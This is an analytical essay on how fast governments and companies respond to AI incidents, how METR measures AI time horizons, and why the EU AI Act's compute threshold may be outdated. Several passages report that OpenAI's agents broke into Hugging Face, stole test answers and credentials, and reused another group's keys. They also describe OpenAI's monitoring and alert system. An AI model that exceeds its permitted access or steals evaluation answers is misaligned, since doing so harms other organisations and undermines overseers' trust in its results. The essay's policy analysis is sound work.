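OpenAI also tried to shorten its recognition lag. Its new monitoring system is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of picking up worrying behaviour. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm; otherwise they are expected to stop the activity. An hour would be much shorter than 11 days, but it is a target and applies only to behaviour the monitors pick up. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

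Recognition can take much longer when the victim has to wait for someone else to report a problem. On 18 June of the same summer, an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was breached. The Australian government did not receive a report of the breach until 10 September, 84 days later. Unless officials had already noticed it themselves, they could not begin to decide on a response before then. It is unclear from these dates how much of the delay came before the breach was discovered and how much came after, and a reporting deadline would shorten only the second part.

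### Do warning shots make government quick?

Some people hope that a warning shot, meaning a limited but visible disaster, will push governments to act before a much larger one. The lags in these cases partly support that hope.

| Case | Clock starts | Recognition | Decision | Implementation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA PATRIOT Act | attacks of 11 September 2001 | under 1 day | 45 days | immediate for many powers | about 45 days |
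| Bank rescue | near-collapse of Bear Stearns, March 2008 | about 6 months | 18 days | 25 days | about 7½ months |
| 737 MAX grounding | first crash, 29 October 2018 | 135 days | same day | hours | 135 days |
| Export controls on Anthropic | Amazon's call, 11 June 2026 | under 1 day, together with decision | see recognition | under 5 hours | about 1 day |
| OpenAI's response to the intrusion | agents' first known activity, 9 July 2026 | 11 days | same day | up to 9 days | 11 to 20 days |
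| White House accord | OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July 2026 | 70 days, together with decision | see recognition | no enforceable duty | – |
| Medicare portal breach | breach of 18 June 2026 | up to 84 days before the government could respond | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The Hugging Face intrusion prompted members of Congress to introduce the Kill Switch and FRONTIER bills within two days of OpenAI (2026) admitting its part in it, but both were still pending in December. On 29 September, Donald Trump and six technology companies agreed to a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors for advanced AI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord was voluntary. A company could therefore ignore it without breaking any law. The intrusion was probably not the accord's only cause, because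 OpenAI had warned about Astra in the meantime.

The response may have been weak because the intrusion was too mild. The 2001 attacks killed almost 3,000 people, and the two 737 MAX crashes killed 346, whereas OpenAI's agents stole test answers and some credentials. A more harmful incident might well produce a law in a few weeks. But relying on that means waiting for an incident bad enough to overcome the opposition and mild enough to leave time for a response, and there is no guarantee that one will happen.

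The June order poses a different problem for the warning-shot theory. It followed a report of a jailbreak that had harmed nobody, yet it was the fastest government action of them all. The real break-in a month later led mainly to voluntary steps by OpenAI. This may be partly because OpenAI had already blocked the test when the public learned of its models' role, and because a ban on foreign customers would have done little about agents that OpenAI was running internally. The administration's worse relationship with Anthropic may also have contributed. Whether the government had a suitable power and wanted to use it seems to have mattered more than how serious the incident was.

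A government that already has the power and believes the warning can act in about a day. A company can block a dangerous test within hours of realising that something is wrong, although OpenAI did not report until 23 July that the research models involved had been shut down. A new statute took between 18 and 45 days after two of the worst shocks in recent American history, and drafts were already partly prepared. These figures leave out the time it takes to notice the danger. Judging by OpenAI's experience, a realistic minimum for a danger that nobody reports in advance is probably two or three weeks rather than a day, even for a company acting on its own systems.

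### Can temporary measures buy time for lasting ones?

The quick measures of 2026 were all executive, voluntary or temporary. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call a president's direct use of his own powers to regulate the economy "presidential regulation". According to a review of their work in Jotwell, an online law journal, presidents like it because they do not have to follow the notice-and-comment procedure that agencies normally use for new rules, and because courts review presidents' actions less closely. Congress has also given presidents sweeping emergency powers in advance.

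The steps that presidents skip let outsiders see a decision coming and object to it. Meyer and Sitaraman therefore consider this kind of regulation less transparent, less accountable and less stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, apply this criticism to the events of June, when informal negotiations ended the restrictions on both Anthropic and OpenAI within weeks. The letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of the security concern, so the order was hard to contest and would have been hard for another company to learn from.

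Critics with different politics made similar complaints. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the American approach volatile and argues that it undercuts safety worldwide. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* reports that Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who generally favour light regulation, warned that unexplained orders would make companies hold back new models. People who want AI development to slow down might welcome that, but arbitrary orders could also make companies less willing to share bad news with officials, which would lengthen the recognition lag in the next emergency.

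Defenders of temporary measures usually argue that they only have to hold off the danger while people work out something better. For example, the FAA kept the 737 MAX grounded for 20 months while Boeing redesigned the software, and Congress reformed aircraft certification in December 2020. But a temporary measure can also make a hurried decision hard to undo. Congress set 16 of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, then extended them briefly and made 14 permanent in 2006.

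In 2026 companies spent the time mostly on technical repairs. Anthropic developed a better classifier during the 18 days and promised the government earlier access to its most capable models. OpenAI used its pauses to isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring. The disruption also increased demand for permanent rules. Anthropic called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) relays a Politico report that executives who had backed deregulation now wanted a formal framework.

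But the measures ended too soon for anyone to write such a framework. If Congress needs about three months to pass a bill that most members already support, the June controls would have had to last five times as long as they did. Congress had not passed either of the July bills when OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

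## How fast are AI capabilities growing?

The regulatory lags so far range from about a day to more than seven years. The best-known measurement of how much AI changes over such periods comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

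### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began with 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. A computer scores every task.

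METR hired skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on most of the tasks. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that reduces the effect of one very slow attempt. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human times. They then gave each model about eight tries at every task and recorded each try as a success or a failure.

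Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. The researchers therefore fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of success, $t$ is the time the task takes a person, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is 50%, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon.

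The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. For example, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon five times shorter should succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks but only 20% of 50-hour tasks. The gap can be wider. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* puts that model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes.

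A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The even chance of success is an average across tasks, and a model's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed knew little about each project beforehand, so their times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of an experienced employee.

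### The doubling times

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. There were signs that growth was speeding up, since o3 was well above the line and models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days.

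METR (2026) repeated the exercise in January 2026 with more long tasks. It found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Both estimates use the same data and differ only in where the trend starts. METR also warned that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks, and in March it corrected a statistical error that had made some recent horizons up to 20% too long.

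On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which gives new results for public models after adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the time horizon is now doubling every 3.6 months, and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

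| Estimate | Period | Doubling time of the 50% horizon | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update, as Faisal reports it | recent models | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 10-fold |

All the recent estimates are much shorter than the original seven months. But the November estimate is between the two January estimates, so the series does not show that growth sped up again during 2026.

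The difference between these growth rates matters most over long delays. Over one month, the horizon grows by about 11% at the 2025 rate and 21% at the November rate. Over the 40 months between the AI Act's proposal and its entry into force, it would grow about 60-fold at the 2025 rate and more than 2,000-fold at the November rate.

### Why the newest figures are the least certain

METR can measure a model's horizon precisely only if its tests include both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the newest models couldn't do. It estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, but with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would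 take about 13 months to grow from 5 hours to 66.

The tasks behind the original trend had mostly taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's February progress report (2026). The January suite had 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. In May, METR added a notice to its chart that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. The longer tasks in the November update should help, but their lengths are partly estimates too. Timing people on a week-long task takes a week of a skilled person's time for every attempt, including failed ones.

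Automatic scoring also limits which kinds of work METR can test. It suits coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and where reinforcement learning has improved models most. For the November update, METR therefore added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

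Models are improving at hard-to-check work such as designing tests. METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at this task, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A design can presumably meet a minimum standard and still not be one that researchers would use. Two verbal grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends in hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

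### Measures other than METR's

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has applied a similar method to hacking. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, it reported that new models were ahead of its cyber trend and calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. Faster growth in hacking ability matters more for regulators than faster growth in general programming skill, because hacking ability is more directly dangerous.

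The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On OpenAI's internal version of the index, progress has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

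The index has no doubling time because its zero point is arbitrary. A model that scores 160 is not twice as capable as one that scores 80, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Some forecasters convert points into time horizons anyway. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, describes a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. At that rate, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months if the index rises 14 points a year, and every 3.7 months if it rises 16.4. This is close to METR's own figure but does not independently confirm that figure, because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR had measured.

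Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any scale can show how fast AI is improving. Showing that progress is speeding up requires a scale on which an extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, and he argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. Time horizons are measured in a fixed unit, but going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may not be the same improvement as going from one-week tasks to two-week tasks. A doubling time therefore measures how fast task length is growing, and only indirectly how fast general capability is growing.

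Epoch AI is concerned that the recent acceleration it found may be limited to work with checkable answers. Growth sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth, WeirdML V2, in which models have no access to external tools. For WeirdML V2, however, Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Public tests leave out models that companies have not released. Anthropic invited METR to examine some of these, which METR did in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining test scores for released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees.

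The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* At that rate, the index would rise about as much in one year as it used to in two. This comparison is open to Lewis's objection that a point near the top of the index may not represent the same improvement as a point lower down.

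Lorica reports that the estimate also varied from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR treated the benchmarks, and was only 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Taking all its evidence together, METR put the speed-up at about twofold, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue for a single jump in 2026 and otherwise no change of pace. The three unreleased models are hard to reconcile with that reading. Outsiders who rely on public models may therefore learn of an acceleration months after it begins, which adds to the recognition lag.

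METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted. If the effects of AI use and other causes simply add up, Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI assistance.

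Others attribute less of the acceleration to AI. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. He also suggests that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. These explanations are at least partly compatible with METR's, because a company can buy more of other inputs besides training compute.

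Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. These estimates came from informal polls and interviews, and people are often poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. If the estimates were accurate, something other than employees' own output must have been limiting the research, because the pace of progress only about doubled.

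Outsiders cannot easily check these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the 80% figure rests largely on METR's judgment. The 1.9 figure has firmer support, at least for tasks with clear answers.

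### Evidence from real work

The strongest evidence against reading METR's chart literally comes from the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, updated in November, reports how often coding agents complete the tasks its researchers actually give them. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

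These figures are far below what METR's results would suggest for models that can supposedly handle a week's work half the time. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is already adjusted upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's chart are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one.

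Part of this gap probably arises because METR and OpenAI count different people's time. When Kwa and colleagues tested models on METR's own programming work, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the people who maintained the code. METR's horizons use times from people like the contractors, whereas OpenAI's tasks come from experts who know the project. If the same ratio applied at OpenAI, the 33-fold gap would shrink to between two- and sevenfold. The rest could easily be due to OpenAI's work being messier, since mistakes seldom have serious consequences in METR's tasks, which never involve working with other people.

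Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human times are seriously flawed because METR took them from a very small and biased sample of people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in those times could matter. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, although some tasks had few or no successful attempts. The reanalysis carried the uncertainty in these times through to the final estimates and also tried counting the failed attempts.

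The doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting failed attempts made them 28% to 47% longer, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people remains untested. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, which could change the doubling time itself. The reanalysis also needs checking, because it is a blog post from late November and AI wrote nearly all of its code.

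The trend holds up better than the levels because, if METR's times are all three times too long, every model's horizon is also three times too long, but the ratio between this year's horizon and last year's is unchanged. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error shifts the date on which models reach a given horizon by about four months, and a constant 33-fold gap shifts it by about 18 months. An 18-month delay would be very useful to a legislature, but it is still shorter than the AI Act's original two-year wait between entry into force and its stand-alone high-risk duties.

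A constant gap between METR's time horizons and real-world ones would only postpone the problem, but Naam argues that the gap is widening. He finds that the length of real-world tasks that OpenAI's models complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If that continued, the time horizon for useful work would take much longer than 3.6 months to double.

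OpenAI's figures give some support to both sides. If we fit METR's type of curve to the two bands of task length, using the geometric midpoint of each, the 50% point rises from about 50 minutes in March to about 2.2 hours in October, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% point rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. Agents got much better at long tasks but hardly more reliable on short ones. This is a crude calculation from four percentages, and the 80% points lie well outside the data, but it shows how the same agents could be improving quickly by one standard and slowly by another.

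According to the iXBT article, OpenAI warns that staff may also have given agents a different mix of work as the models improved. If researchers moved on to harder requests, the success rates would understate the models' progress. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but those tasks are tidier than real work.

Naam's evidence is a good reason not to tell a legislator that AI can now do a week of a researcher's work. It is weaker evidence about growth, because his comparison covers about four months at one company. Kwa and colleagues found similar trends on tidier and messier tasks, but they tested older models, and even the messier tasks were fairly tidy. For planning, a doubling time of about four months seems reasonable for well-defined software tasks. The doubling time for open-ended work could be considerably longer, and nobody has measured it well.

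### From task length to danger

None of these series measures danger. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl caution in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that developers sometimes optimise models for benchmarks in ways that carry over poorly to real use. This makes it hard to predict even economic effects from benchmark scores. Predicting danger is harder still, because there are further steps between what a model can do and what happens.

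Take deliberate misuse. If the hazard is small, it is roughly

$$\text{hazard} \approx N \times a \times p$$

where $N$ is the number of people with access to a capable model, $a$ is the average number of serious attacks each of them attempts in a year, and $p$ is the chance that an attempt ends in catastrophe. With 100,000 users, one attempt a year for every 10,000 of them, and a 0.1% chance of success, the hazard is about 1% a year. A longer time horizon directly affects only $p$.

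Even then, doubling the horizon may not double $p$. Suppose an attack takes 40 hours of skilled work, and a model's success falls with task length in the way Kwa and colleagues typically found. Raising the model's horizon from 2.5 to 5 hours nearly doubles its chance of completing the attack, from about 8% to 14%. Raising the horizon from 40 to 80 hours increases the chance only from 50% to about 65%. Because the chance can't exceed 100%, still longer horizons add danger mainly by making more ambitious attacks feasible.

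Useful work and attacks also require different success rates. A company may want a model that succeeds at least 80% of the time, because checking its failures is expensive. A much lower rate is enough for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed. With a 10% chance each time, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. Naam's 16-minute horizon would therefore offer little reassurance if failed attempts had few consequences for the attacker, but more if the first failure alerted the victim.

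Access to a model can change overnight while its capability stays the same. If a developer opened a model to 100 times as many people, and the new users were as likely to attempt attacks as the old ones, the hazard would rise 100-fold, or more than six doublings. METR's chart would not change. In the other direction, the June export controls cut off every user within hours.

Intent is harder to track, and an accident can cause a catastrophe that nobody wanted. For example, no criminal told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. The risk of such accidents depends less on the number of malicious users than on how many agents a company runs, what it lets them access, and how closely it monitors them.

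Defences can lower the hazard even as models improve. A model that finds software flaws can help both attackers and software makers, so the harm depends partly on whether the makers fix a flaw before attackers exploit it. Two countries with access to the same models could face quite different hazards, depending on how quickly their hospitals and banks install updates.

Capabilities can spread before regulators act. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5, that ability had already spread before the government had the model withdrawn. Damage can also spread without longer time horizons, as when OpenAI agents reused another group's keys.

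## Do laws on AI go out of date before they take effect?

The table below shows how many times the time horizon would double during each of four delays, at three doubling times. The figures in brackets show how many times longer the tasks would become. The shortest delay, one year, is about what the EU needed for its ban on AI systems that produce abusive sexual images. The longest, six and a half years, is roughly the time from the AI Act's proposal to its stand-alone high-risk duties. Seven months is METR's original doubling time, and four months is close to its recent estimates. Twelve months is a guess at slower growth in open-ended work.

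| Delay | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 (2-fold) | 1.7 (3-fold) | 3 (8-fold) |
| 2 years | 2 (4-fold) | 3.4 (11-fold) | 6 (64-fold) |
| 4 years | 4 (16-fold) | 6.9 (116-fold) | 12 (about 4,100-fold) |
| 6.5 years | 6.5 (91-fold) | 11.1 (about 2,300-fold) | 19.5 (about 740,000-fold) |

Growth like that in the middle column has already happened once, when the time horizon doubled nearly 12 times in the six years between GPT-2 and o3. The bottom right cell is less reliable. Growth at that rate would turn a one-hour horizon into about 370 years of full-time work, and nobody has seen four-month doublings last nearly as long as the period that cell covers.

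AI capability can double many times before a law takes effect without making the law out of date. A ban on abusive sexual images, for example, is as suitable after 20 doublings as it was before the first. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, points out that the image of law racing technology assumes that both have a measurable stage of progress. METR has a unit for AI capability, but there is no unit for how advanced a law is. A law is out of date if the facts about the technology that its wording depends on have changed, as they did for two parts of the AI Act.

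### The late addition of general-purpose models

The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by intended use, so a system for screening job applicants would face strict duties and a spam filter would not. According to Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), the proposal did not define general-purpose AI and addressed only systems designed for specific purposes.

A large language model doesn't fit this scheme, because the same model can screen applicants, filter spam and do thousands of other jobs. Its developer doesn't choose among these uses, so a law that sorts AI systems by use sets few requirements for the developer. A company that built a hiring tool on the model would have had duties, but it could not examine or repair the model as well as the developer could. Any flaw in the model could also affect every other product built on it.

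Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, disputes the usual story that ChatGPT took the negotiators by surprise in late 2022. His employer, the Future of Life Institute, was among those who warned in August 2021, four months after the proposal, of a gap in the Act's coverage of general-purpose AI. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, suggested that such systems might need separate treatment. France took up the question in 2022, and by the end of that year the member states had agreed that providers should have some obligations. Parliament added a tiered scheme in June 2023, and negotiators settled the final version that December. Uuk is partly crediting his own organisation, but the dates support his view that people in Brussels knew about the problem before ChatGPT made it urgent.

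Despite the early warning in August 2021, the Commission could not enforce the general-purpose duties until August 2026, five years later. At one doubling every seven months, that is between eight and nine doublings. Reaching a political agreement took a little under half of that time, and bringing it into effect took the rest.

Faster lawmaking might have made things worse, however. If the EU had adopted the original proposal within 18 months, it would have had a law without rules for general-purpose models just before ChatGPT came out, and it would have needed an amending law to add them. The long negotiation instead gave lawmakers time to rewrite the outdated proposal before it became law.

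### The training-compute threshold

The AI Act has stricter duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and belongs in this group if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ operations (individual steps of arithmetic) to train it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes this threshold as the most concrete of several ways to classify a model.

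The training compute threshold was always an indirect measure of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that capability is an imperfect guide to risk and that training compute is a less direct one. The link between compute and capability has also weakened since lawmakers agreed on the threshold in 2023.

Better methods are one reason a compute threshold can go out of date. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists better data, new model designs and more efficient algorithms among the ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute. Suppose such improvements halve the operations needed for a given capability every year. After three years, a developer could use an eighth of the operations, or $1.25 \times 10^{24}$, to match a model that had only just crossed the threshold. The presumption would not apply to the new model,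 even though it would be as capable as the old one.

Developers and customers can also spend more computation when they use a model, by letting it work on a problem for longer before it answers. The threshold covers only training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for the effect, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten and inference means running a model that is already trained:

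$$\text{effective orders of magnitude} = \text{orders of training} + 0.7 \times \text{orders of extra inference}$$

Suppose a model was trained with $10^{24}$ operations, a tenth of the EU threshold. If someone runs it with 10,000 times the usual computation, or four extra orders of magnitude, it gains the equivalent of 2.8 orders of training computation and performs about as well as a model trained with $10^{26.8}$ operations. To match a model at the threshold, it needs to gain only one order, which takes $1/0.7$, or about 1.4, extra orders of inference, roughly 27 times the usual computation. The 0.7 is approximate, and the research that Ord cites gives a range from 0.5 to 1, so the multiple could be anywhere between 10 and 100.

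The formula doesn't mean that anyone can turn a small model into a leading one. Many of the techniques stop helping beyond a certain point, and they work best on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The extra computation also costs money each time someone uses the model. But an attacker may need high performance on only a few tasks, and could afford to spend heavily on them. The limits are also moving. OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

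Ord was writing when larger training runs seemed to be bringing disappointing gains, but training compute has turned out to matter more than that suggested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly came from techniques applied after initial training, including more computation at the time of use, but that more compute for initial training still helped. The threshold is therefore still some guide to capability, though a weaker one than it was.

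Regulators could also try to count the computation a model uses when it runs. The same model would then be above or below the threshold depending on how a customer ran it, and the developer might not know which when releasing it. Ord describes this as a shift from regulating dangerous objects to regulating dangerous uses, which is harder.

The EU threshold can also be too broad. Lawmakers chose it to pick out a handful of the most advanced models. By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had probably passed it, and two had passed $10^{26}$, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months. The threshold could therefore cover large models that are far from the frontier while missing a small model that is very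 capable when it runs for a long time.

The Commission knew about the problem. Its research arm had published studies that covered the threshold, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). An internal note listed a review of the threshold as a priority for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April Bertuzzi found that the Commission had not committed to an update, even though experts and EU governments had urged one. Critics were calling the threshold outdated four months before the Commission could enforce the duties that depend on it.

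The duties can still apply to a model below the numerical threshold, because the Commission can classify it as posing systemic risk on other grounds. But the Commission must first notice the model and make a case, whereas a model above the threshold is classified automatically.

According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition contains no number and moves with the frontier, so it can stop covering a model whose abilities haven't changed. If time horizons double every four months, today's leading model will be three doublings behind the frontier in a year and might fall outside the definition. Whether it would be any less dangerous depends on how much defences had improved by then.

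American lawmakers could make the same mistake with a threshold based on cost. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to developers of the most expensive systems. Ord cites an estimate that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 has been falling about fourfold a year. If the final bill sets a fixed dollar amount, a model that costs $100 million to train today might cost about $6 million in two years, and its developer might no longer be covered.

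### Why much of the law may not need to keep up

Bennett Moses observes that many inventions raise no legal problem at all. The electric can opener saves time, but nobody had to change the law because of it. She divides the problems that new technology does cause into four kinds:

- People may want a new law to ban, limit or encourage something that was not possible before.
- Lawyers may be unsure how an existing rule applies to the new activity.
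- A rule may cover too much or too little, because its authors did not have the new activity in mind.
- A rule may be obsolete, because the premise that justified it is no longer true.

The Delaney Clause clearly became obsolete, because it rested on the belief that carcinogens were rare. The AI Act's problems are mostly different. The reasons for regulating hiring tools were as good in 2023 as in 2021, but the proposal covered too little. The compute threshold covers both too much and too little, and will become obsolete only if training compute stops being a useful guide to capability. The distinction matters in practice because lawmakers can often extend a rule that covers too little without giving up what it already does.

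In 1996, Frank Easterbrook, an American federal judge, argued in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* that the best way to learn the law about horses is to study the general law of property, contracts and injuries, and that the same was true of computer networks. He expected whatever he knew about networks to be outdated within five years, if not five months, so he thought it futile to tailor the law to them. Dickinson (2026) makes a similar case about AI in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that existing law on fraud, injury and contracts can deal with new technologies, while rules written for one technology tend to be brittle and to favour established companies.

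The compute threshold is a good example of the brittleness Dickinson describes. But Easterbrook was writing about property, and his remedy was to make rights clear so that people could bargain over them. The potential victims of an AI catastrophe are too numerous to bargain with a developer, and most would not know they needed to. Tort law has a related weakness, since it mainly acts after the harm. The prospect of damages may make a company careful, but a company cannot pay damages that exceed its assets.

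Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, reply directly to Easterbrook, arguing that general principles suited simpler digital systems but that AI is too opaque and autonomous for them. Opacity could make negligence hard to prove, because someone who sues usually has to show what the defendant did wrong and that it caused the harm, and even the developer may be unable to explain why a model acted as it did. Autonomy could also cause trouble, because courts tend to ask whether the harm was foreseeable, and a developer may say truthfully that it did not expect its agents to break into another company.

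Currie and colleagues reply in an editorial that gives examples without testing whether general law fails in them. One is a McDonald's AI tool that could not understand customers' orders, a problem that does not seem to need a new statute. Another is Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT over privacy, imposed within months of its release. They use the ban to illustrate the pacing problem, but it also shows regulators applying a general privacy law that predated ChatGPT.

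Their argument is stronger as a case for making developers keep and disclose records. A court can apply old principles to a new system only if somebody can find out what the system did. Duties to report serious incidents or submit to an audit would help, and they don't have to be tied to a level of capability. A developer whose agents break into another company can report it the same way whether the agents' time horizon is two hours or 200 hours.

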